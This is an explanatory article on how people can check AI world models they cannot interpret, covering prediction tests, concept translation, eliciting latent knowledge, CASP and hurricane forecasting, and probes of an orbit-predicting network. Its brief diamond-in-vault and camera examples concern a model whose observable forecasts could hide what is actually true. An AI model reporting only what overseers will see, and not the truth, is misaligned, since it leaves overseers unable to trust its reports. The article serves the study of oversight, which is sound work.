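# Checking an AI's unfamiliar model of the world: testing its predictions or translating its concepts

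## What it means to check a model nobody understands

A machine-learning system that forecasts events has a world model, an internal representation of the part of the world it forecasts. This model consists of the states and rules from which the system derives its predictions. Engineers do not write them by hand. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the forecasts fit the data, and nothing in the procedure forces the result to use human concepts. People can check such a model by comparing its predictions with what happens, or they can try to work out what its internal quantities stand for.

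Planetary motion is a simple example. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a neural network with 109 million adjustable parameters on simulated solar systems. The network received the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals and had to predict the next position. On solar systems outside the training data, its R² (the share of the variation in the true positions that the predictions account for) was above 0.9999. The network's internals are layers of unlabelled numbers, any of which might track a mass, a velocity, a mixture of the two, or something physicists have no word for. Vafa and colleagues tested how the network adapts to new tasks and did not decode those numbers. A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), begins with the question of why the network had formed no representation of gravitational force.

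One justification for relying on such a network is its record. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defends computational reliabilism, the view that an algorithm's output is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it. The signs of reliability include formal methods, performance metrics and the competence of the experts who built and maintain the algorithm, and nobody has to reveal its inner workings. This seems right for predicting next week's position of a planet much like the ones already tested. It is less obviously right for someone who wants to use the same network to work out the force on a spacecraft. That use lacks enough evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to be about. The philosopher Emily Sullivan calls this shortage "link uncertainty", and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) takes up the term. On Sullivan's view, link uncertainty limits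 scientific understanding, but opacity by itself does not.

### States, observations and maps between them

A little notation keeps the pieces apart. It appears in *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, a worked example that came out of a week's work with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A person's world model has four parts:

- S, the set of states the world could be in, as the person conceives of it;
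- P, a probability distribution over histories of those states, which covers both how things are likely to start and how one moment leads to the next;
- Ω, the set of possible observations, such as video frames or telescope readings;
- O, a function from states to observations, so that O(s) is what the person would see if the world were in state s.

The AI has its own S′, P′ and O′. It shares Ω with the person, since both read the same instruments.

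To make a forecast, an idealised AI starts from P′ and discards every history that O′ shows to be incompatible with the observations so far. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one, then applies O′ to the surviving histories to get a distribution over the next observation:

P′(next | past) = P′(histories that yield both past and next) ÷ P′(histories that yield past)

A prediction test compares this distribution with the observation that follows. The states in S′ do not appear in the comparison because the calculation has already summed over them. Two systems with quite different states but the same distribution over Ω will therefore get the same score on every possible prediction test.

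A translation is a map c from S′ to S. Applying c to each state in S′ turns the AI's probabilities over S′ into probabilities over S, which give the answer to a person's question.

### An example with cells and objects

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives an example set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The AI models the grid cell by cell, so S′ contains patterns of cells and P′ follows the rules exactly. The human sees only the total number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and has built a model of objects from these counts. In that model, an object of type D takes up five cells and drifts diagonally, "stable" things sit still, and "active" patches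 grow and shrink at random and emit a D on 2% of steps. The human's P gives only a 2% chance that a D emerges, but the exact pattern of cells determines whether one does.

Players of the game call type D a glider. It has five live cells and recreates its shape one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. Another five-cell pattern, the boat, never moves. A block with either pattern alone at its centre has a count of 5, and the count stays at 5 in both cases for nearly 2,000 steps, until the glider reaches the block's edge.

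Suppose that, given the counts so far, the AI assigns a probability of 0.7 to a glider and 0.3 to a boat. It predicts a count of 5, and the model passes the test when the next count is 5. It would also have passed with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, because both patterns give a count of 5. The translation c scans each cell pattern for the glider's shape, writes "a D is here" wherever it finds one, and labels the boat "stable". Applied to the AI's probabilities, it gives a 0.7 chance that a D is moving outward. Someone deciding whether to build in the next block wants that probability now, but couldn't get it from the counts for another 2,000 steps.

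Christiano and colleagues apply the same method to the example of a guarded diamond. The AI's model has a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person's has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" or "inside a robber's pack". The translation searches those points for the diamond, then picks the person's value that covers its location. Much of the detail is lost, as it should be, because many arrangements of matter count as a diamond in a vault.

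These examples make translation look easier than it is likely to be, because every human object in them corresponds to a definite pattern in the machine's terms. Christiano and colleagues find a clean split between atoms and solid bodies useful to imagine but unlikely. They worry far more about messy mismatches, in which the machine's variables are neither finer nor coarser versions of human ones and may not look like abstractions at all. An alien model is a world model whose variables match no concept that people now use, and it may be right or wrong.

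### Terms

An ontology is the set of basic categories and variables that a person or machine uses to describe the world. One ontology for the Game of Life consists of cells, and another consists of gliders and stable objects.

"World model" has no settled meaning. Vafa and colleagues use it for a state space together with a mapping from inputs to states. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires more: an account of hidden state, of how observations arise from it, and of how actions change it. In the notation above, these are S, O, and a P that depends on what the agent does. A model of the planets can leave out the dependence on action, but a system that chooses what to do needs it because it uses forecasts to compare possible actions.

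A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses internally but that does not appear in its observable output. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives Neptune as an example. Astronomers inferred the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and it stayed latent in their models until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. The paper defines a variable as latent relative to a particular agent, so a quantity can be latent for a person and observable for a machine with better sensors. Sharing the sensor data with the person may not help much. In another of the paper's examples, a drone streams its camera and laser range data to a human operator, who receives all of it but cannot interpret it, while the drone's software makes good guesses about the shapes and distances of objects.

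*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when a person's latent variable must be recoverable from a machine's. Suppose the person and the machine assign the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable that accounts for all the dependence between them, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent variable is fixed. Then the person's latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of the machine's, whatever the machine's happens to be, if and only if the person's can be determined from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium roughly qualifies. Two well-separated portions of the gas have the same temperature, so either portion is enough to determine it, and given that temperature their details are independent.

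The difference between a glider and a boat does not qualify during those first 2,000 steps, because no count reveals it. A system could forecast all the counts perfectly without a variable for that difference, and c would then have nothing to read. So c is not guaranteed to work, though it still might. Wentworth and Lorell themselves point to signs that concepts converge in practice: children learn words from a handful of examples, and today's networks seem to contain many recognisable human concepts.

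A case is out of distribution when it is unlike the cases on which a model was trained or tested. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the idea with weather reports. If temperatures in training are normally distributed around 10°C with a standard deviation of 5°C, fewer than one report in 700 exceeds 25°C. In a country where the mean is 20°C and the standard deviation 4°C, roughly one in ten does. A long forecast can have a similar effect, because the model must work from its own earlier outputs, including their errors. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a video model to predict a swinging pendulum one step ahead, then let them run for 400 steps. The first version's typical error in the angle was 0.88 radians, about 50 degrees. The second, which advanced the pendulum through learned equations of motion, had a typical error of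 0.22 radians.

### When a network contains a world model

These definitions do not yet tell an experimenter when to conclude that a particular network has a model of a particular thing. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a criterion. Call the network's internal state z, and let M be a simplified copy of the world's structure, such as a floor plan for a robot vacuum cleaner. The world at a given moment, w, has a place φ(w) in the simplified copy. The network contains the world model M if there is a function g such that

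g(z) = φ(w), at least approximately, whenever the world is in state w.

Both g and φ must come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance. Otherwise the criterion would be empty, since a complicated enough g could do all the modelling itself. The usual choice for g is a linear probe, which is a linear function fitted to a network's activations to see whether a chosen quantity can be read from them. In the notation used here, g is a translation c that has to be simple.

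Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. The model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could read M from the input data. Raw counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear picture of facts such as which capital belongs to which country, so this condition rules out more than one might expect. The model is "emergent" only if no equally simple function could read M from the output, as it could if the training task had been to report M. It is "causal" if the network's output depends on it. Their example of a causal model comes from a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and had a single neuron that tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

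Accuracy is not part of the criterion. Li and colleagues note that one could write a program that predicts every board position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to credit the table with a model of the game. For most real subjects nobody can write w down mathematically, so the practical option is to require that φ be something a person can describe. An alien model could then be orderly and correct but fail the test because no one thought to probe for its variables. A failed probe may therefore mean either that the network has no coherent model or that the experimenter lacks the concept.

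### Three questions

Discussions of whether an AI's model is any good often run together three things:

1. Are its predictions right?
2. Is its internal account of the world right?
3. Can people use that account to judge a decision?

The lookup table predicts correctly but contains no explanation of what it predicts. A system given the exact rules of the Game of Life but only block counts as data has the right explanation, yet will often make vague predictions. A correct cell-by-cell description of a block has a million entries per step, which is no use to a person who wants to know whether something is about to leave the block.

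*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) gives the most careful argument for separating reliability from faithfulness. A reliability check compares a model's outputs with what happens, while a faithfulness check compares an explanation of the model with the model itself. Neither examines the structure of the phenomenon, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model leaves open whether the world works the way the model does. Establishing that requires other evidence, such as independent theory or experiments on the phenomenon. A reliabilist who follows Durán may reply that a good track record is enough. Oh and Jin accept this for prediction but not for claims about mechanism, which seems right.

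Their concern is science, where the aim is to learn how something works. A decision brings in what people value, and people value things described in their own ontology. An early treatment of this problem, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), considers an agent whose utility function U is defined on the states of an old ontology when a new one replaces it. The proposed remedy is a map that gives, for each new state, a probability distribution over the old ones. With c as that map, the value of one of the AI's states is the average of U over the human states it might correspond to:

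value(s′) = Σ c(s | s′) × U(s), summed over all s in S

If U depended only on what people will observe, c would drop out of the formula, and a good forecast of Ω would be enough to choose between plans. The term c remains whenever two states look the same but differ in value, as an intact diamond and a convincing picture of one do. How much people need translation to judge an AI's decisions therefore depends on how much of what they care about will show up in Ω, and whether it will show up in time for them to act.

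## How tested predictions earn trust, and why this is cheap in physics

When the things people care about show up in their observations, they can learn a good deal about a model by testing its predictions, even if they cannot follow its workings. Neptune, the earlier example of a latent variable, is useful here too, partly because the astronomer who predicted its position later tried the same method again and failed.

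Either an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off its expected path, or Newton's law of gravity needed a correction far from the Sun. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed a planet, worked backwards from the discrepancies to its position, and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. The test had four steps:

1. Fix the prediction in advance. Le Verrier's letter named a position before Galle had looked there.
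2. Choose a case where rival accounts differ. A corrected law of gravity gave no reason to expect a planet at that spot.
3. Measure. Galle searched on 23 September 1846, the day the letter arrived, and found Neptune within a degree of the predicted position.
4. Update. Shift belief towards the accounts that made the result likely, in proportion to how much likelier they made it.

Bayes' rule gives the last step an exact form:

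odds after = odds before × P(result | theory) ÷ P(result | rival)

One rival explanation for Le Verrier's success is a lucky guess. Planets stay close to a single circle around the sky, so a random guess along its 360 degrees has about one chance in 180 of landing within a degree of the planet. If Le Verrier's theory made success nearly certain, Galle's observation multiplied the odds of the theory over luck by about 180.

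Le Verrier predicted Neptune's position well but got its distance and mass wrong. He put it about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, instead of 30, and made it about twice as massive as it is. These errors roughly cancelled in the years around the discovery, so a test on one night could not reveal them. A few decades later, his orbit would have put the planet well away from its true position.

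### What ten successes are worth

Suppose a theory makes ten independent predictions, each with a one in a thousand chance of coming true by luck, and all ten come true. The probability of that happening by luck is (1/1000)^10, or 10^−30. If the theory made each success nearly certain, the results multiply the odds in its favour by about 10^30. Someone who started with odds of a billion to one against the theory would now have odds of about 10^21 to one in its favour.

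If a rival theory makes the same ten predictions, both theories give the results a probability close to one. The ratio of the two probabilities is one, so the results don't change the odds between the theories. A thousand more shared successes wouldn't change them either. Any two models that differ only in their hidden states have this problem.

The figure of 10^30 also assumes that the predictions are independent. Ten forecasts of the same storm, issued six hours apart, may all succeed for the same reason. Luck is seldom the only mundane explanation for success. Suppose there was a one-in-a-million chance that the forecaster had seen the answers. Ten successes are as likely after a leak as they are if the theory is right, so they don't make a leak any less likely relative to the theory. Once luck has been ruled out, a leak may be the strongest remaining alternative. Organisers of good tests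 therefore work hard to keep the answers from the people making the predictions.

Le Verrier's second attempt shows what happens when a prediction fails. Mercury's orbit turns slowly around the Sun, and in 1859 he reported that it turned 38 arcseconds per century faster than the known planets could explain. He again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor reported a dark spot crossing the Sun, Le Verrier calculated an orbit from the sighting, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. He predicted a crossing for March 1877, but observers who watched for it saw nothing. Believers adjusted the orbit, since a missed crossing was evidence against only the orbit that implied it, but each failure left fewer possible orbits. By 1915, better measurements had put the unexplained motion at 43 arcseconds per century, and Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity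 accounted for it that year without an extra planet.

So the law needed a correction after all, close to the Sun instead of far from it. Newton's theory had about as good a record as any theory has had, but it was less accurate where gravity is stronger.

### How many clean trials are enough

Often the question is how frequently a system fails, and it has not failed yet. Let p be the unknown chance of failure on each trial, and suppose that n trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, find the p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

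(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If the failure rate were any higher than that, n trials in a row without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, and state it for n above 30. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* applies it to a hospital that moves low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks to beds without heart monitors. After six months and 100 patients, nobody has come to harm, but the true risk could still be about 3%, which many hospitals would find too high.

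It takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that failures occur less than once in a thousand trials, and about three million to show that they occur less than once in a million. The trials must also resemble the cases where people will use the system, and somebody must be able to recognise a failure when it happens. If half of all failures go unnoticed, n trials with no observed failures support an upper bound of only about 6/n on the failure rate.

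### What makes a test cheap

Physics can usually run this many trials, for reasons that Galle's search for Neptune illustrates. He had an answer within hours. He saw a point of light that was missing from his star chart, and other astronomers could look for it on the next clear night. If Le Verrier had been wrong, Galle would have lost only a night's work. The prediction also had no effect on Neptune's position.

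That last condition is easy to overlook because physicists rarely have to think about it. An electron does not change its behavior to pass a test. Forecasting a hurricane's path doesn't change the path either, but a frightening forecast of the deaths it will cause may lead people to evacuate and so turn out wrong. Scoring the path forecast is straightforward, but to score the forecast of deaths, someone has to estimate how many people would have died without it.

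"Cheap" here means that each further trial costs little. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, cost billions, but once it was running, each additional collision cost almost nothing and harmed nobody. Not every prediction in physics meets all the conditions. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but detectors didn't register one until 2015, and a few other predictions were too dangerous to test just by trying them. Physicists could accept the wait for gravitational waves because general relativity was passing other tests in the meantime and no urgent decision depended on that prediction.

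Even the easiest test relies on the assumption that a theory will apply tomorrow and elsewhere as it does here today, which the test cannot check. Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, call this the regularity assumption. Any argument for it from past experience takes it for granted, which is David Hume's problem of induction. Kaiser and colleagues conclude that observation can show a theory to be false but never prove it true. In most of physics the assumption has held up so well that people stop noticing it, but it failed when Newton's theory of gravity was applied to Mercury's orbit.

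Quantum mechanics has earned trust through its predictions alone, while physicists still disagree about what it describes. Its calculations of the electron's magnetism agree with measurement to about one part in a trillion, and engineers use it to design lasers and transistors without needing to settle the disagreement. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. In David Bohm's interpretation, there is one world, where a wave guides particles that always have definite positions. The two interpretations give the same probabilities for standard experiments, so by the arithmetic above, the results cannot favour either.

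### Opaque predictors in blind trials

People now judge several opaque AI systems in the same way. The strictest example is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a trial held every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the task is to predict the shape from the sequence. In the latest round, the organisers find structures that laboratories are about to solve, release the sequences, and collect predictions before the answers are published (CASP, 2026). Independent assessors, who may not compete in the part they assess, then compare the predictions with experiment. Because the structures are unpublished, a predictor can hardly have memorised them, which solves most of the leak problem.

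AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, largely solved the problem for single proteins in the 2020 round. The usual score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the predicted chain lies close to its experimental position. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median of the best scores passed 90 in 2020 and has barely risen since, probably because the experiments are no more exact than that. In the 2024 round, 110 research groups submitted over 128,000 predictions. For three targets, an assessor could use the predicted shapes to suggest improvements to the experimental ones, and neither this nor the scoring required anyone to decode AlphaFold's internal variables.

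The same trials also show where predictions should be trusted less. For complexes of several proteins, the median score for contacts between them was about 0.8 out of 1, and scores were poor for three of the eight complexes in which an antibody or similar molecule binds to another molecule. Neural networks did no better than older methods on RNA, which has far fewer known structures to train on. In one typical RNA target, the closest prediction got most of the standard pairings right but missed all six of the unusual ones. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* advises caution even with single proteins if they have no detectable relatives among known structures. This is the out-of-distribution problem again, and the testers could find where it begins by trial because a bad prediction did them little harm.

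CASP also asks predictors how accurate they expect their own structures to be, and checks those estimates. The organisers have found them consistently reliable for proteins. The estimates therefore give biologists some warning of which parts of a predicted structure to doubt when they have a new protein and no experiment to compare with.

Results from the 2026 round came out at a conference in Rome. According to Mao and Yang (2026, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*), a joint team from Nankai University and China's National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin placed first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system runs several prediction engines in parallel and then selects among the candidate structures. We can't tell from a ranking how closely the winning structures matched experiment, or how much the weak areas have improved.

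Hurricane forecasting is a harder case, because people must act on the predictions. The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours for each storm, with positions and wind speeds up to five days ahead. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, explain the scoring. After the season, the center compares each forecast as originally issued with its best reconstruction of what the storm did. It then compares the error with that of a simple baseline, which uses only past storm behaviour and the storm's current motion:

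skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

Without the baseline, every forecaster would look good in a season of storms that were easy to predict. The official Atlantic forecasts for 2025 had a skill of 72% at two days, meaning their average error was 28% of the baseline's.

Google DeepMind's weather model, a neural network trained on past weather, did slightly better than the official Atlantic hurricane track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it beat the official forecasts from two to five days ahead. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) reports a preliminary comparison of five-day track forecasts in the Atlantic. The DeepMind model's average error was 165 nautical miles, while the main US weather model, which solves known equations of the atmosphere, had an average error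 of 360. Forecasters understood the US model far better but had much less reason to rely on it for a storm's position five days ahead.

The model's lead grew in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to 6 September, its five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than the official ones, and its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate. In October, a disagreement between forecasts allowed a direct test. Conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). The storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle.

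One storm is weak evidence. Wallace Hogsett, the center's science and operations officer, told Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, that performance over a whole season matters more. But even a season is a small sample. The center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, but they covered only 13 named storms, and its comparison with DeepMind's model leaves out the first two. If the model had made no serious miss in the other 11, its true rate of serious misses could still be as high as 24% of storms, by the exact version of the 3/n rule. The 2026 Atlantic season added ten named storms, and only Isaias became a hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The Pacific was much busier, and its storms add useful evidence if what works there also works in the Atlantic.

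A model that predicts one quantity well may predict another badly. In 2025, the European weather centre's AI model predicted the paths of storms better than the centre's physics-based model did, but it showed "no skill whatsoever" in predicting their strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Someone who had checked only the predicted paths might have trusted the model on strength too. In August 2026, its developers introduced a correction that, in tests on the previous season's storms, cut the error in strength to a third of what it had been.

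The center limited the harm from such faults by verifying AI models before using them for decisions, as WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026) describes, and by consulting them alongside the older ones. Its forecasters also want consistency between runs, which average error doesn't measure. Lowry notes that DeepMind's model had much lower track errors than its nearest competitors for Hurricane Lowell in September 2026, but its forecasts at first jumped erratically from one run to the next. Human forecasters give up some accuracy to avoid this, because a forecast that swings every six hours is a poor basis for ordering an evacuation. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told KJZZ that not knowing why the model gets the right answer makes meteorologists a little uncomfortable. They use it anyway, which seems reasonable given its record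 and the other models they can compare it with.

### Proofs that nobody needs to follow

A machine-checked proof can cover infinitely many cases, while a test record covers only a finite number, however long it grows. A proof checker, such as the program Lean, takes a proof written in a formal language and confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by permitted rules. The reader doesn't have to find the proof illuminating, or even readable. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a checked proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. A child can understand this result, but the proof depends on 633 special arrangements of regions that few people would care to work through by hand.

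People still have to understand a theorem's statement, including its definitions. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who reads the minus sign in the ordinary way may believe something that nobody has proved. Contradictory assumptions are a worse problem. If a theorem is about bridges that satisfy two incompatible conditions, no such bridge exists, so the checker will accept both a proof that they never collapse and a proof that they always do.

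An incomprehensible proof is therefore much less of a problem than an incomprehensible theorem. If the theorem used variables from an unfamiliar model, a proof checker could confirm it and people would still not know what they had learned. Even a theorem about a bridge stated in plain terms describes a mathematical model of the bridge, and only measurement can establish that the steel bridge resembles the model.

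### What success entitles people to believe

Physicists disagree about how much this inability to follow a model matters. In Malone's *AI's black box problem* (Physics World, 2026), David Sutherland, a theoretical physicist at the University of Glasgow, ranks reproducibility above interpretability. Admir Greljo of the University of Basel goes further and sees no fundamental reason why fully autonomous AI scientists could not eventually emerge. People could check their work by repeating the calculations and testing the predictions. Particle physics already works partly like this. Physicists can test a machine-learning classifier on simulated collisions, where they know the right answer, without following how it weighs the evidence. Malone cites an estimate that, without machine learning, physicists would have needed 15% to 125% more data to measure Higgs boson decays equally well.

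Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, object that this mistakes the purpose of science. They think science aims at understanding, which means knowing how things depend on one another well enough to say what would have happened under different circumstances. By that standard, AlphaFold falls short because it gives a protein's folded shape without showing why the chain folds that way, and even an oracle that always predicted correctly would not be doing science. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues from the history of astronomy. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre predicted planetary positions for a thousand years using circles upon circles, while Newton found a single law that also explained tides and falling apples. The essay is right about this gain in scope, but it plays down the gain in accuracy.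 Kepler's tables of 1627 were much more accurate than earlier ones.

Part of this disagreement could be tested. To answer a "what would have happened if" question, a model has to predict a changed case, and an experimenter can often make the change and check the prediction. A model that passed enough of these tests would have shown much of what Thais and colleagues ask for, but no person would have understood anything. That lack of understanding matters a great deal to someone who wants to know why proteins fold, but hardly at all to someone who only needs the shape of one protein.

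Kaiser and colleagues describe another possibility, in which the AI remains opaque but outputs a mathematical theory in concepts that scientists share. Scientists could then test the theory and reason with it, much as they do with a human theorist's work without measuring the theorist's brain. This would suit Greljo, and it would meet much of the demand for understanding, provided that human concepts are adequate for the theory, which they may not be if the AI's model is alien.

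Philosophers have argued for decades about whether successful prediction is evidence that a theory's hidden parts are real. In 1975, Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument that it is: unless our theories are at least roughly true, their success would be a miracle. In Bayesian terms, success is strong evidence of truth because it is likely if a theory is true and very unlikely if it is false. But the factor of 10^30 counts only against luck. It doesn't count against a false theory that makes the same predictions, so the no-miracles argument needs some further reason, such as simplicity, to set such theories aside.

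A theory can predict superbly and still be wrong about what its variables stand for. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light implied that a small disc should cast a shadow with a bright spot at its centre. Siméon Poisson thought this absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. The prediction was impressive, yet Fresnel took the waves to be vibrations of an ether, which physicists have since abandoned. Those who treat predictive success as evidence of truth reply that much of his mathematics survived, so his success did reflect something true. That is a fair reply, but they still have to accept that he was wrong about what the waves were.

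Bas van Fraassen drew a more cautious conclusion in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Scientists discard theories that fail, so it is no miracle that those still in use succeed. In his view, constructive empiricism, accepting a theory requires believing only that it is right about everything observable. A physicist can use electrons in every calculation and remain agnostic about whether they exist. For an AI's model, this would mean trusting its forecasts without taking a position on whether the states in S′ exist.

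Van Fraassen's position offers less reassurance about AI than it may seem to, because he counts as observable anything a person could see if suitably placed. Jupiter's moons are observable because a traveller could go and look at them, and so is a diamond in a locked vault. If a model predicts only the picture from the vault's camera, a perfect record supports belief in its predictions of future pictures. It doesn't show whether the diamond is still there, even though the diamond is observable too.

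## Same predictions, different inner models: the planetary orbit experiments

A few lines of algebra show how widely two models can differ inside and still make the same forecasts.

### A change of variables that no forecast can detect

Suppose a predictor has three parts. An encoder e turns the observations so far, x, into an internal state. A rule f moves that state forward by one time step, and a decoder d turns a state into a predicted observation. The predictor's forecast for the next step is d(f(e(x))). To forecast k steps ahead, it applies f k times before decoding.

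Now take any invertible function g on the internal states. It may relabel, stretch or scramble them, as long as g⁻¹ can undo the damage. Replace e with g∘e, f with g∘f∘g⁻¹, and d with d∘g⁻¹, where ∘ means that the function on the right acts first. The new predictor's forecast is

(d∘g⁻¹) ∘ (g∘f∘g⁻¹) ∘ (g∘e) = d∘f∘e

because each g⁻¹ cancels the g next to it. When f acts k times, the extra pairs cancel in the same way. The two predictors therefore agree on every forecast from every input, however far ahead, though they may not share a single internal state. Since g could be almost anything, no amount of forecasting data can fix the internal variables.

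Let g be the invertible map from the first predictor's states to the second's. If a map c translates the first predictor's states into human terms, then c∘g⁻¹ translates the second's. So either both predictors have a translation or neither does, but c may be simple while c∘g⁻¹ is too complicated to be useful.

Astronomers routinely use a g of this kind. A planet moving in a plane around a star of known mass has a state of four numbers, two for its position and two for its velocity. Four other numbers describe the same state: the size of the planet's elliptical orbit, how elongated the ellipse is, which way it points, and how far along it the planet is. Masuda and Nunota (2026), in *On the Reparameterization Between Cartesian Position–Velocity Vectors and Orbital Elements*, work out how probabilities change in the conversion. The conversion works in both directions for any closed orbit except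 a perfect circle, which has no long axis to define its orientation.

With positions and velocities, all the numbers keep changing, and f computes the star's pull at each step. With the ellipse's numbers, three stay constant and the fourth, suitably measured, grows at a steady rate. The first version of f looks like Newton's physics and the second like Kepler's geometry, but they give the same forecasts for one planet and one star. The choice can still matter for computation. Masuda and Nunota find that positions and velocities make an orbit easier to fit when observations cover only part of it.

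### How Vafa and colleagues tested for Newton's variables

The planetary network from the start of this reference is a good case for asking which version a machine has found. Vafa and colleagues trained it on ten million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each, about 20 billion tokens (the discrete symbols the network reads and writes). They divided each coordinate axis, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 AU wide. One AU is the Earth's average distance from the Sun. Half of the sequences gave positions every week and half every six months.

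The forecasts were excellent. One step ahead, their mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the last position, and 100 steps ahead it was still about 1,000 times smaller. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa said that Kepler and Newton predicted orbits about equally well, but Newton had the advantage that his ideas carried over to new tasks. The test Vafa and his colleagues devised uses such new tasks.

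They call it an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill gaps in the data one way rather than another. Every learner must have one, because limited data never dictate what comes next. For the orbits, the probe went as follows:

1. Choose a candidate world model. Here it was Newton's, whose state consists of relative positions, relative velocities and masses.
2. Invent a quantity that depends only on that state, such as a linear combination of its components.
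3. Fine-tune a copy of the network, which means training it further, on 100 examples of the invented quantity.
4. Have the copy predict the quantity for orbits it has no labels for.
5. Repeat with 100 invented data sets, and check whether orbits in similar states tend to get similar predictions. An "oracle" that receives the true state sets the standard.

If a network organises orbits by their Newtonian state, it should make similar predictions for two orbits in nearly the same state, whatever quantity it has just learned to predict. But this network often made different predictions for such orbits. It also often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

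The probe gives evidence about a network's structure from its behaviour alone, without translating its concepts. This is possible despite the algebra above because two networks that make the same forecasts may still learn a new task differently. However, someone must first name a candidate world model, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

The score also depends on the choice of invented quantities. A linear combination of positions and velocities is a complicated function of an ellipse's size, shape and direction. A network that stored perfect ellipses might need far more than 100 examples to learn it, and so would score poorly. The result is therefore good evidence that the network does not extrapolate in Newton's variables, but weaker evidence that it has no coherent account at all.

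Experiments with the board game Othello show more clearly what a network may learn instead. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks that almost always predicted legal moves to reconstruct the board. The reconstructions had pieces in the wrong places, but often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. The networks seem to have learned which next moves are legal without distinguishing between boards that allow the same ones. Networks that scored better on the probe tended to do better on new tasks that depend on the board, such as judging which player has more pieces.

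### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues then tested the network directly on one Newtonian quantity, gravitational force. They fine-tuned it on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, with the true force given at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force poorly at the rest. A simple method that copied the force from the two most similar known states did well with the same labels, so there was enough information to succeed.

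In a larger version of the experiment, the researchers used 10,000 solar systems and had the network predict only the strength of the force. A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so no network could learn it from positions alone. The researchers therefore included two labelled forces from every test system, so that the network only had to get the dependence on distance right. They then ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the network's predictions.

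| Sample | Best formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

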